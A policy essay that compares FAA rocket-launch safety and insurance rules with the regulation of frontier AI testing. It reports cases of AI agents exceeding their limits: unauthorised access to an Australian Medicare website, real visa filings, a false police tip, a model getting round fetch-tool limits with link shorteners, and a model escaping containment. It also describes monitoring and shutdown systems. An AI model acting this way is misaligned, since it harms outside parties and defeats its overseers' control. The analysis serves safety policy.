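The FAA's method starts with a list of reasonably foreseeable failures, and leaving a failure out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. There is no agreed list for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot yet identify all the large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities.

AI failures also have no debris footprint. Regulators in other industries can limit a risk assessment to people within a set area. Koessler and colleagues report that US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant when they assess individual risk and people within 50 miles when they assess risk to society. For AI, the area may have to be the whole world, since developers serve customers everywhere and a cyberattack can reach any system on the internet. The possible damage also has no clear upper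 bound, because a model's effects can spread through other computers or through the people it helps.

Unlike falling debris, a person who wants to cause harm with an AI model can choose a vulnerable target and keep trying after a safeguard blocks the first attempt. The probability of harm therefore depends on how many such people have access to the model, how skilled they are and what they want. Companies cannot estimate this alone, because governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

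Even with better data, a regulator would have to choose what to compare an AI model with. Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some existing level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. One company might compare its model with a world without AI, and another with a world that already contains its competitors' models. If every company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can conclude that its own model adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

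AI tests are also harder to count than launches, because a developer could describe six months of internal use as one test or as thousands. If the limit applied to each test, a developer could increase the total risk permitted by dividing the work into smaller tests. A yearly limit would avoid this. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might fit the business cycle, but a one-year limit would miss the harm if someone took several years to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon.

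### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards before continuing. The ability might be finding software flaws or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Testers can measure ability more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

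Koessler and colleagues recommend using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. A company would first decide what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to harm, and use it to work out how capable a model could become before the risk was too high. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on this capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying risk limit.

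A regulator could not simply copy that limit from another industry, because accepted risks vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A regulator could instead weigh costs against benefits, but many of AI's potential benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not show up in company revenue. Some industries use two limits. They forbid activities whose risk exceeds the higher one. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this standard vague, but it would give an AI developer a reason to improve safeguards beyond the minimum.

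A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures themselves or require outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate different steps of the same scenario. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, and another how much it helps with obtaining the material. Nobody could then easily adjust an estimate to bring the final figure under the limit.

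*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to supply the missing numbers by basing limits for misuse on expected harm, as the FAA does for launches. Its method divides a risk into representative scenarios, estimates the harm that would occur without AI, and adds the extra harm AI makes possible. It then uses benchmark scores to gauge how much a given model changes these estimates. For biological weapons, however, the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit.

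*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to estimate the risk of harms that nobody has seen. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and another estimates their likelihood and cost as an insurance underwriter would. The groups should be independent because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely. The method produces distributions of possible losses, but uncertainty remains about scenarios that nobody writes.

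*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises capability thresholds for mainly capturing whether harm is possible and often neglecting the circumstances that determine how likely it is. This is a serious weakness if a threshold is meant to replace the collective limit on expected casualties. But the FAA also ignores likelihood when it uses conditional expected casualties to decide how good a flight safety system must be. Capability thresholds could similarly determine how strong the safeguards on an AI model must be. If a regulator learned that a model could break into well-defended networks, it could require stronger isolation without first estimating how often the model would try.

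Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise, much as the FAA does in its safety review.

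Their sample objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For an event with exactly 1,000 deaths, that limit equals 0.0001 expected deaths a year, the same number as the FAA's collective limit for each launch. But the objective sets the same probability limit for larger events. A system with almost a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing ten million people would pass, even though its expected deaths would be almost one a year, nearly 10,000 times as many.

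The simplest safety case argues that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Once a model is that capable, the developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Critics in other industries argue that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they improve safety, although most practitioners consider them effective.

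The scope of a safety case may be its most useful part for a regulator. A developer can make a much stronger case for a model on an isolated network with 20 named testers than for the same model with thousands of customers. The case should also expire when the conditions change. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model and must write a new safety case once improvements exceed that margin.

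### Who pays when a launch causes damage

The risk limits protect people and a few critical assets, but not ordinary property. After one Starship launch, residents of the nearby town of Port Isabel had broken windows and damaged cars, according to the law firm Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*. A flight can cause such damage and still comply with every limit in the table. Taft thought SpaceX would probably compensate the residents through the insurance the FAA requires.

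Congress created the current arrangement in 1988, partly because the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention make a country that conducts a launch liable for damage that the space object causes to another country. The United States wanted private companies to share that cost.

The FAA first calculates the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it could reasonably expect a launch to cause. Under eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions*, a loss to third parties (people and companies outside the launch) counts if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property and personnel involved in the launch, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. The FAA simulates tens of thousands of accidents and values each casualty at $3 million, a figure it has not changed since 1986.

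The FAA, not actuaries, chose the 1 in 10 million cut-off, and it did so to produce a reasonable insurance requirement. The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory committee from the aerospace and aviation industries, quotes the agency's reasoning from 1996. The FAA believed that launches from government sites had at most about a 1 in a million chance of hurting a third party. With a cut-off at that level, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and operators would have needed no insurance. The agency thought Congress could not have intended that, so it chose a lower probability.

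The committee wants to raise the cut-off to 1 in a million, arguing that third-party claims have been a small fraction of the required cover. This change would generally reduce the insurance that operators must buy. The committee also complains that the FAA refused it full access to the reports behind the calculations. It wants to keep the figure of $3 million per casualty, even though it cites average settlements of $5.2 million for deaths in US light-aircraft and similar accidents. Casualties account for about 80% of the third-party requirement for flights, so a more realistic value could raise the cost of insurance substantially.

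The operator must insure against the maximum probable loss, or show that it can pay in another way. eCFR's *§ 440.9 Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities* caps the required coverage at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property. Either cap can be lower if the market does not offer that much insurance at a reasonable price. The liability policy must also protect the operator's customers, its contractors and the US government.

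The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) requires SpaceX to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each Starship flight and $48 million for hazardous preparations on the ground. Insurance requirements are often around $100 million. At $3 million per casualty, the flight insurance would cover about 167 casualties. Because $500 million is the legal maximum, the licence doesn't show whether the FAA estimated a higher loss.

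Everyone who takes part in a launch must also sign a cross-waiver, a promise not to sue the other participants over their own losses. According to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility*, the waivers protect the operator, its customers, any crew and passengers, the contractors of each, and the US government, among others. If a rocket destroys a customer's satellite, the customer bears the loss or claims on its own insurance. The waivers do not affect the public's right to sue.

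If successful third-party claims exceed the required insurance, the government may cover up to $1.5 billion of the excess, which is called indemnification. That ceiling is in 1989 dollars, and inflation has since more than doubled it. Under eCFR's *§ 440.19 United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the FAA prepares a compensation plan, the President submits it to Congress, and Congress has to approve it. The government does not pay for damage that a company caused by wilful misconduct. Above the ceiling, the liable company would again be responsible.

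Congress has repeatedly treated indemnification as temporary. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend it by three years. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §50915*, it now applies only to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. Experimental permits do not qualify.

### Whether an AI loss can be insured

Some losses from AI tests resemble losses that insurers already cover. If a model broke into another company's computers, the costs would include investigating the breach, repairing the systems and compensating for lost business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies, held by developers or the businesses harmed, to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. A regulator could use the costs of such harms to estimate a maximum probable loss for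 a test with restricted access.

Insurance rules modeled on the FAA's would not solve the problem of AI catastrophes, because two FAA rules together keep very large accidents from affecting how much insurance is required. The FAA counts an accident towards the maximum probable loss, which determines the insurance requirement, only if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. An accident with that probability stays within the collective risk limit only if it causes no more than 1,000 casualties. Any larger accident on the ground is therefore either too likely for the FAA to license the launch or too unlikely to affect the insurance requirement. This makes sense for rockets, since few plausible accidents would hurt so many people, but for AI it would leave out the accidents that worry regulators most.

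The sums are also far too small. At the FAA's value of $3 million each, ten million casualties would cost $30 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. No insurer could pay that, and a government promise to pay it would mean little in the middle of such a disaster.

Some proposals for covering AI losses are modeled on nuclear insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the three layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In a similar scheme for AI, the industry would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss and the government would pay the rest. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models to help them price the risk.

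The collective layer, which would require all developers to contribute after one of them caused a disaster, is the main improvement on launch insurance. It would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' precautions. It would suit an industry with a few large companies, though a single accident could affect all of them and leave them less able to pay.

Government cover for AI tests would also need narrower conditions than cover for launches. The launch rules exclude wilful misconduct but not carelessness, so under the same rules an AI developer with weak security could still qualify. The government also takes over covered claims from the first dollar once the required insurance period ends. That period suits damage that appears soon after a flight. If someone stole a model's weights during a test and used them two years later, taxpayers could have to pay the whole bill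 under such a rule, up to the ceiling.

Liability law could make developers bear more of the cost of damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and it argues for similar responsibility in AI. Under US negligence law, a company cannot excuse carelessness merely by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, courts might expect AI developers to follow voluntary safety standards. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have set its own definition of the duty of care, but the EU abandoned it in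 early 2025.

A victim who sues must still show that the model caused the harm, and the developer may hold most of the evidence. Even a successful claim comes after the damage. Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability for nuclear power limits what a company pays, not the harm an accident can do. For an isolated evaluation or a small trial with outside customers, a regulator could require insurance, using a fixed sum if it could not calculate the probable loss. Insurance would not be a reason to allow a test that could cause losses nobody could repay.

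## Who is exposed: people under the flight path and people online

A rocket that may well fail can still meet the FAA's risk limits if few people are in its way. Starship's early flights relied heavily on keeping people away, and their failures showed that much of the burden can fall on pilots, passengers and islanders who had no say in the test.

### Keeping people out of the way

Starship's route is the first protection for people below. SpaceX launches from the Texas coast, so the rocket is soon over the Gulf of Mexico. On the 2025 flights, it then crossed the Caribbean, which has inhabited islands and busy air routes, before reaching the open Atlantic.

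The operator also works out hazard areas, the regions of land, sea and air where debris could fall. It must publicise, survey, control or evacuate them as needed to meet the risk limits. Local authorities close the road and beach beside the Texas pad, the Coast Guard warns ships, and the FAA sends notices to pilots.

The FAA has two ways to protect aircraft from falling debris. It can close a hazard area before lift-off and keep it closed whether or not anything goes wrong, or it can plan a debris response area and close it only if the vehicle breaks up. A debris response area costs airlines almost nothing when the flight succeeds. But if the flight fails, aircraft may be inside the area and have to leave while the wreckage is still falling. Controllers must learn of the failure, work out where the debris is heading and reach every pilot in time.

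When the FAA approved up to five Starship launches a year in 2022, it expected the effect on air traffic to be "minor or minimal", similar to that of bad weather. It predicted that no airport would need to close and no aircraft would lose access to the airspace for long. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later compared this forecast with what happened in 2025.

### Flights 7 and 8

ProPublica used agency documents, air traffic control recordings, flight-tracking data, photographs, videos, and interviews with pilots and passengers. This evidence shows which aircraft were inside the closed areas and how long they waited, but not how close the debris came to them. SpaceX gave the government its estimates of where the wreckage fell, but neither the company nor the agencies released them.

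Before Flight 7 lifted off on 16 January 2025, the US Space Force helped the FAA draw debris response areas using computer models. The booster returned to its tower, but about 90 seconds later SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage, which caught fire and exploded. The FAA then closed a strip of airspace hundreds of miles long, from around the Bahamas to just east of St Martin, and a smaller triangle south of Key West. At least 11 aircraft were in the closed airspace, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave.

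The FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes to protect aircraft, but several began to run low on fuel while they waited outside it, including an Iberia flight from Madrid with 283 people on board. Its pilot told controllers that the plane could not wait, declared an emergency and flew through the debris zone to San Juan, after a controller warned that this would be at the pilot's own risk. The plane landed safely.

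Fragments of Starship came down across an area nearly the size of New Jersey. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and damaged a car. Nobody was hurt. An aircraft is much more vulnerable than a car because it hits debris at high speed. Aaron Boley, who studies the danger that space objects pose to aviation, told ProPublica that a 300-gram piece could destroy an aircraft. The pieces that washed ashore included large, intact tanks.

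The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 80,000 members, asked the FAA to suspend Starship tests until investigators had found and corrected the cause of the explosion. It complained that crews had learned which areas were dangerous only afterward, too late to plan around them. The FAA replied that it would consider how to give crews more information before a launch.

For Flight 8, on 6 March, the FAA sent pilots the coordinates of the possible debris zones an hour and 40 minutes before lift-off. Both were larger than before. The upper stage again exploded on the way up, and the FAA activated the closures less than two minutes later. At least five aircraft were already inside, because the FAA had only warned pilots that it might close the airspace. They left within minutes. On one of them, a Frontier Airlines flight from the Dominican Republic, passengers filmed the burning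 debris before the pilot announced that the plane was too close and would turn back.

The FAA reopened the airspace after about 30 minutes, and said the Space Force had told it that all the debris was down. The Space Force told ProPublica that it had not tracked the debris in real time and had relied partly on computer models. Outside engineers doubted that such models could be precise, because how long a fragment takes to fall depends on its size, shape and material, and on the wind. Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, had told a conference that the debris from Flight 7 took hours to reach the ground, yet the FAA had reopened that airspace after about 86 minutes. The last pieces to land may have been too light to endanger an aircraft, so the FAA did not necessarily reopen the airspace too soon. Neither the agency nor SpaceX answered ProPublica's questions about the difference.

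ProPublica also found a map that the government drew up three months after Flight 7 to assess effects on marine life. Its possible debris area was more than three times as large as the airspace the FAA had closed. The map is weaker evidence because, as both agencies involved pointed out, it covered many possible launches, whereas the FAA plans each closure for a single launch.

The FAA said that it limits the number of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable", and that no aircraft was at risk after Flight 8. Kelvin Coleman, who ran its commercial space office at the time, said the risk had stayed within the legal limits but thought the agency should examine its methods closely as launches become more frequent. The FAA did not suspend the licence. Delta Air Lines said Flight 7 had minimal effect on its operations. SpaceX did not respond to ProPublica, though it has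 said publicly that it learns from its failures. Diez wanted the FAA to have better real-time knowledge of where vehicles and their debris are.

Even if the FAA is right about the limits, the pilots could have good reason to complain, because the limit for aircraft covers only hits by debris. It does not cover fuel shortages, sudden turns in crowded airspace or extra work for controllers, which can also cause accidents.

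### A larger closure and a route over land

In mid-May 2025 British officials, worried about the UK's Caribbean territories, asked the United States to change Starship's path or take other precautions. The FAA kept the general route for Flight 9 but closed far more airspace in advance, along a corridor reaching 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site. It expected the closure to affect at least 175 flights, advised the main airport in the Turks and Caicos to close during the launch, and required SpaceX to fly outside peak hours. The agency cited an updated safety analysis and SpaceX's first reuse of a booster. Coleman told ProPublica that the earlier failures and the concerns of Caribbean governments had also influenced the decision.

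The booster blew up over the Gulf on 27 May, and the upper stage broke apart over the Indian Ocean. The FAA activated an emergency closure again, but this time it had to divert only one aircraft and hold one other for 24 minutes. The agency said no debris fell outside the closed area, but pieces of the booster later washed up on Mexican beaches.

The larger closure was safer, but it contradicted the 2022 forecast that no airport would have to close. It was certain to inconvenience many travellers, but it avoided endangering a few if an emergency occurred. This disruption grows as launches become more frequent. In May 2025 the FAA raised the number of Starship launches allowed from Texas from five to 25 a year, and it is now studying "priority airspace" for important launch corridors. Harrison (2026), in *FAA, FCC space-launch actions could significantly affect vertical aviation*, cites a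 projection of more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. Harrison, who works for a helicopter trade association, points out that a closure that means a short detour for an airliner could stop an air ambulance from reaching its patient. Smaller and more predictable hazard areas would help both industries.

SpaceX's plan to reuse the upper stage also weakens the protection the sea provides. A ship in orbit travels eastwards, so it has to approach the tower in Texas from the west, over Mexico. Starship first used this overland return in November 2026, on its 15th flight, and Aviation Week reported that the flight ended with the first tower catch of the ship. When SpaceX sought approval for new routes over Florida and Mexico, the pilots' union opposed testing over densely populated areas before the rocket became more reliable.

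Reliability matters more on such a route. Under the formula for expected casualties, if the population under the path is ten times as dense and the casualty area stays the same, the probability of a break-up must be one-tenth as high to keep the risk constant. Authorities can ask ships and aircraft to stay out of a corridor for an hour, but they cannot evacuate the towns under the path for every reentry. One successful return is weak evidence of how often later ones will fail.

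### Who has agreed to the risk

Flights 7, 8 and 9 carried nobody. When a licensed rocket carries passengers, the law calls them spaceflight participants and, unlike the people underneath, they fly on informed consent. The operator must describe the known hazards in writing, warn that unknown hazards also exist, disclose the vehicle's safety record, and give participants a chance to ask questions before they sign.

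Congress has barred the FAA from most regulation of the safety of people aboard spacecraft until 1 January 2028. The agency may still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an event that nearly did. The reasoning is that detailed standards could hold back a young industry, and that adults may choose to take a risk they understand. Neither reason applies to a person on a beach in the Turks and Caicos. The Iberia passengers had accepted the ordinary risks of air travel, but they had not agreed to the risk from a rocket. The FAA does, however, give people abroad under the flight path the same weight as people in Texas when it calculates risk.

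Workers at neighbouring launch sites fall between the public and people who agreed to take part in the flight, and their risk limit is looser than the public's. They have not agreed to take part, but they know where they work and can follow safety procedures.

The people around an AI test are harder to sort. Staff who run dangerous evaluations resemble a launch crew because they know what they are dealing with. An accountant at the same developer who starts using an unreleased model may know much less. Outside testers and early customers could give informed consent in the spaceflight sense if the developer told them how the model had misbehaved so far, warned them that it might misbehave in new ways, and answered their questions. Clicking to accept terms of service does not meet that standard.

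Customers can accept a risk only for themselves. A hospital might let an experimental agent manage its appointments and accept that the agent could lose some of them, but the patients have not accepted that risk. The patients are bystanders, as are the owner of any other computer the agent reaches and the people whose records are on that computer.

Rocket regulators can be lenient about passenger safety and strict about public safety because passengers and the public face mostly separate dangers. Better seats or a stronger cabin would protect passengers without changing where debris falls. An AI agent usually serves its user by acting on systems that belong to other people, so a single action can help the user and harm a stranger. A regulator could rely mainly on disclosure rules for consenting testers only if the test gave the model no way to affect anyone else.

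### Two tests that reached government websites

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

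The agent was an internal version without a public model's usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

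OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew of it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. So OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it.

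Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australian officials were angry. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access, which it said had happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its handling of the response. It promised to fund better cyber defences and set up a local response task force.

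In the second case, a model in testing at Anthropic was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice version failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

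Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. The State Department's account supports this for the visa forms. A different form could easily have led to greater harm. In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police did not learn that it was false until early October.

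None of the protections used for a launch would have worked in these cases. Nobody could have listed the Medicare website as a place to avoid, because the agent turned to it only after failing elsewhere. A general warning that an AI company was running tests would not have helped, since it would have gone to every website and none could have known whether to act. Governments cannot close the internet for an hour, and a website's owner can hardly take it offline each time somebody tests a model.

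Starship's route was public, so British officials could object before Flight 9. The FAA had reason to listen because it controls only some of the region's airspace and needs other countries to close the rest. Australia had no chance to object because neither OpenAI nor anyone else knew before the test that it would affect Australia. The agent also needed nobody's cooperation to get there. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on an earlier incident in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

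After the visa incident, the White House told AI companies that reporting incidents immediately and repairing any harm was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left the penalties unclear. It also did not mention foreign governments. A launch licence can at least take account of people abroad before the flight, but the owner of a foreign website still depends largely on whether the developer is willing to contact them.

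### Cutting the connection

Developers could run their tests where nobody is exposed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A model can instead work with saved copies of web pages and imitation websites, much as a launch company can fly a rocket over the sea rather than over populated areas.

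This is a good but incomplete reply. Without a live connection, the visa model could not have found the real form when the practice form failed, and the OpenAI agent could not have reached the Medicare server. Licences for early tests, especially tests of hacking ability, should probably require isolation as the norm.

Starship's path across the Caribbean was mostly over water, but there were people under it. Similarly, an AI test with a few permitted connections can reach people online even when the developer believes it is isolated. Anthropic found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

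A developer can also be wrong about whether a test is connected to the internet at all. Anthropic examined several earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It reported that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also blamed a failure of its own operational security. Rocket engineers don't face this problem, because they know that a launch is real. A model that takes the internet for a simulation may attack a company as though it were a practice target, so outsiders are most exposed when everyone involved believes the test can't reach them.

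Isolating evaluations also doesn't protect people exposed at other stages. Anthropic's October report covers internal use as well as evaluations, and employees often need their agents to go online. An isolated model can still harm the staff who rely on its work, or outsiders if somebody steals its weights.

Isolation still postpones the discovery of faults that appear only in realistic use, because an imitation website may not break or change as real ones do, or give a model the same opportunities to misbehave. Similarly, SpaceX learned a great deal from years of flights over water, but it could test returning its ship to the tower only by flying over land.

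A regulator could add an intermediate stage in which the model may reach only websites whose owners have agreed to take part. Unlike a launch hazard area, which keeps people away from the test, this stage would limit the test to those who have agreed to it. The owners would be in a similar position to workers at a neighbouring launch site, with advance notice, a way to block the model and a named person to call. Their agreement would not cover everyone who uses their websites, so they would have to offer separate copies or services where a mistake could affect only the owners themselves. This protection would also depend on the software that restricts the model to the approved websites.

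If a test goes beyond such a list, warnings could come only afterwards, and someone would need to receive them. The FAA could close the airspace within two minutes of Flight 8's loss because controllers were on duty and already talking to the pilots. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare website to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

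## Stopping a test and undoing its effects

Clearing a hazard area limits whom a failing rocket can hit. The operator can also end the flight before the rocket endangers anyone outside that area, and FAA rules define when the operator must do so. These measures protect people well if the danger ends with the test, as it usually does for a rocket, but with AI the danger can continue after the developer switches off the model.

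### How an operator ends a flight

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections that follow it give operators several ways to control the danger. One is physical containment, in which the vehicle has too little energy for any hazard to reach beyond an area the operator has cleared. A rocket bound for orbit has far too much energy for that. Its operator can instead use flight abort, which means ending the flight deliberately when it becomes too dangerous.

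Before launch, the operator works out flight safety limits, which define when it must abort. A limit might be a line on a map that the rocket's predicted impact point must not cross. The limits must keep the flight within the FAA's caps on public risk. Normally they must also require an abort if the rocket can no longer achieve a useful mission and flying on would increase the risk to people in places the operator does not control. The FAA does not count collecting data about a failure as a useful mission, so what SpaceX might learn from a failing rocket does not justify that added risk.

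If a critical measurement is outside its expected range, the operator must also abort before the rocket enters a stretch of flight that would expose many more people to risk.

The limits have to allow for the time between a violation and the abort. Suppose a rocket's predicted impact point is moving at two kilometres per second and the flight safety system takes three seconds to act. The impact point will move six kilometres in that time, so the limit must be at least that far from the area it protects, plus a margin for the spread of debris. The operator must also avoid limits that would trigger an abort when aborting is more dangerous than continuing, since destroying a rocket scatters debris below it.

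The flight safety system must abort the flight when valid data show that the rocket has broken a limit. It must also abort if continuing might break a limit and either the operator has lost reliable tracking or the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the flight safety system.

The stricter of the FAA's two standards for flight safety systems requires the onboard equipment and any ground equipment to each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If an abort needs both, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, the whole system fails about twice in 1,000.

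By the rule of three, an operator that relied only on trials would need about 3,000 successful activations of its flight safety system in a row to show a reliability of 0.999. That many trials would be impractical, so operators combine design analysis with component tests, using a method the FAA accepts. They must also calculate the risk to the public if the system fails. Even a system that activates may work too slowly, as on Starship's first flight, when the rocket took much longer than expected to break up.

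### Commit criteria and the Flight 15 booster

An operator must also list its flight commit criteria, the conditions that must be met before the rocket may launch. They cover surveillance of the hazard areas, the weather, the readiness of safety-critical systems and the risk of hitting something in orbit. If any condition is unmet, the rocket may not launch, even if nobody has shown that launching would be dangerous. The operator must name the people who can order a hold, a launch or an abort, and give them live safety data. If they stop the countdown, the operator must be able to return the rocket to a safe state.

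SpaceX uses the same approach to decide whether a returning Super Heavy booster goes to the launch tower or into the Gulf of Mexico. For a catch on Flight 6, the booster and the tower both had to be ready, and the flight director had to give approval before the end of the boostback burn, the engine firing that sends the booster back towards Texas (Space Explored, 2024). The burn was due to end less than four minutes after lift-off. Universe Today's *Starship's Booster (and Donald Trump) Make a Splash With Sixth Flight Test* reported that automated checks of the tower's hardware triggered an abort of the catch, and the booster came down in the sea. A SpaceX commentator said the booster had not passed the "commit criteria" for returning to the tower, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Skips Tower Catch On Flight 6*.

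SpaceX initially approved the Flight 15 booster for a catch, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch* (Malik, 2026). Late in the booster's coast back towards Texas, its guidance, navigation and control system detected a problem and automatically redirected it to a backup landing area offshore. The booster exploded a few feet above the water about six and a half minutes after lift-off.

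Only 32 of the booster's 33 engines had lit for the boostback burn. SpaceX later attributed the burn's early end to low fuel mass but was still looking for the root cause, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). The guidance system may therefore have detected a fault that began elsewhere.

The diversion protected the tower and the people nearby without anyone having to diagnose the fault first. SpaceX had made diversion the default, so any failed check would trigger it, even after the flight director had approved a catch.

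A safe default works only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. The booster could come down in the nearby Gulf. *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (Smith, 2026) explains that SpaceX had planned several "gates" at which it could decide to bring the upper stage back early. *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) adds that SpaceX could have ended the flight with a controlled splashdown in the ocean. Once the upper stage had begun its descent over Mexico, SpaceX had fewer safe choices.

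### How an AI developer halts a job

OpenAI has described a system for stopping its models that also makes the safe outcome the default. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

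Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping research jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model under test and send the job's identification number to Control Room if they find a serious problem. A job has to keep requesting more output from the computers that run the model, which check each request against the job's permissions. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the computers reject its requests. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

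If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers reject all the requests it governs until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This is stricter than the FAA's similar rule on lost tracking, which requires an abort only if the rocket might go on to break a limit. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

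OpenAI's instructions to staff follow the same principle. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new monitoring tools were designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. The delay that matters under the FAA's rules begins earlier, when the rocket breaks a limit. An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows the difference. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*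 (2026).

A model can do a lot in that time. If one copy sends a request to an outside computer every second, it sends 35 in 35 seconds and 9,000 in two and a half hours. A thousand copies would send nine million in the longer period. A regulator should therefore ask how much time passes in total between a harmful action and the model's last output, and limit how much the model can do in that time. The developer could cap the number of outside requests or hold each one briefly before sending it.

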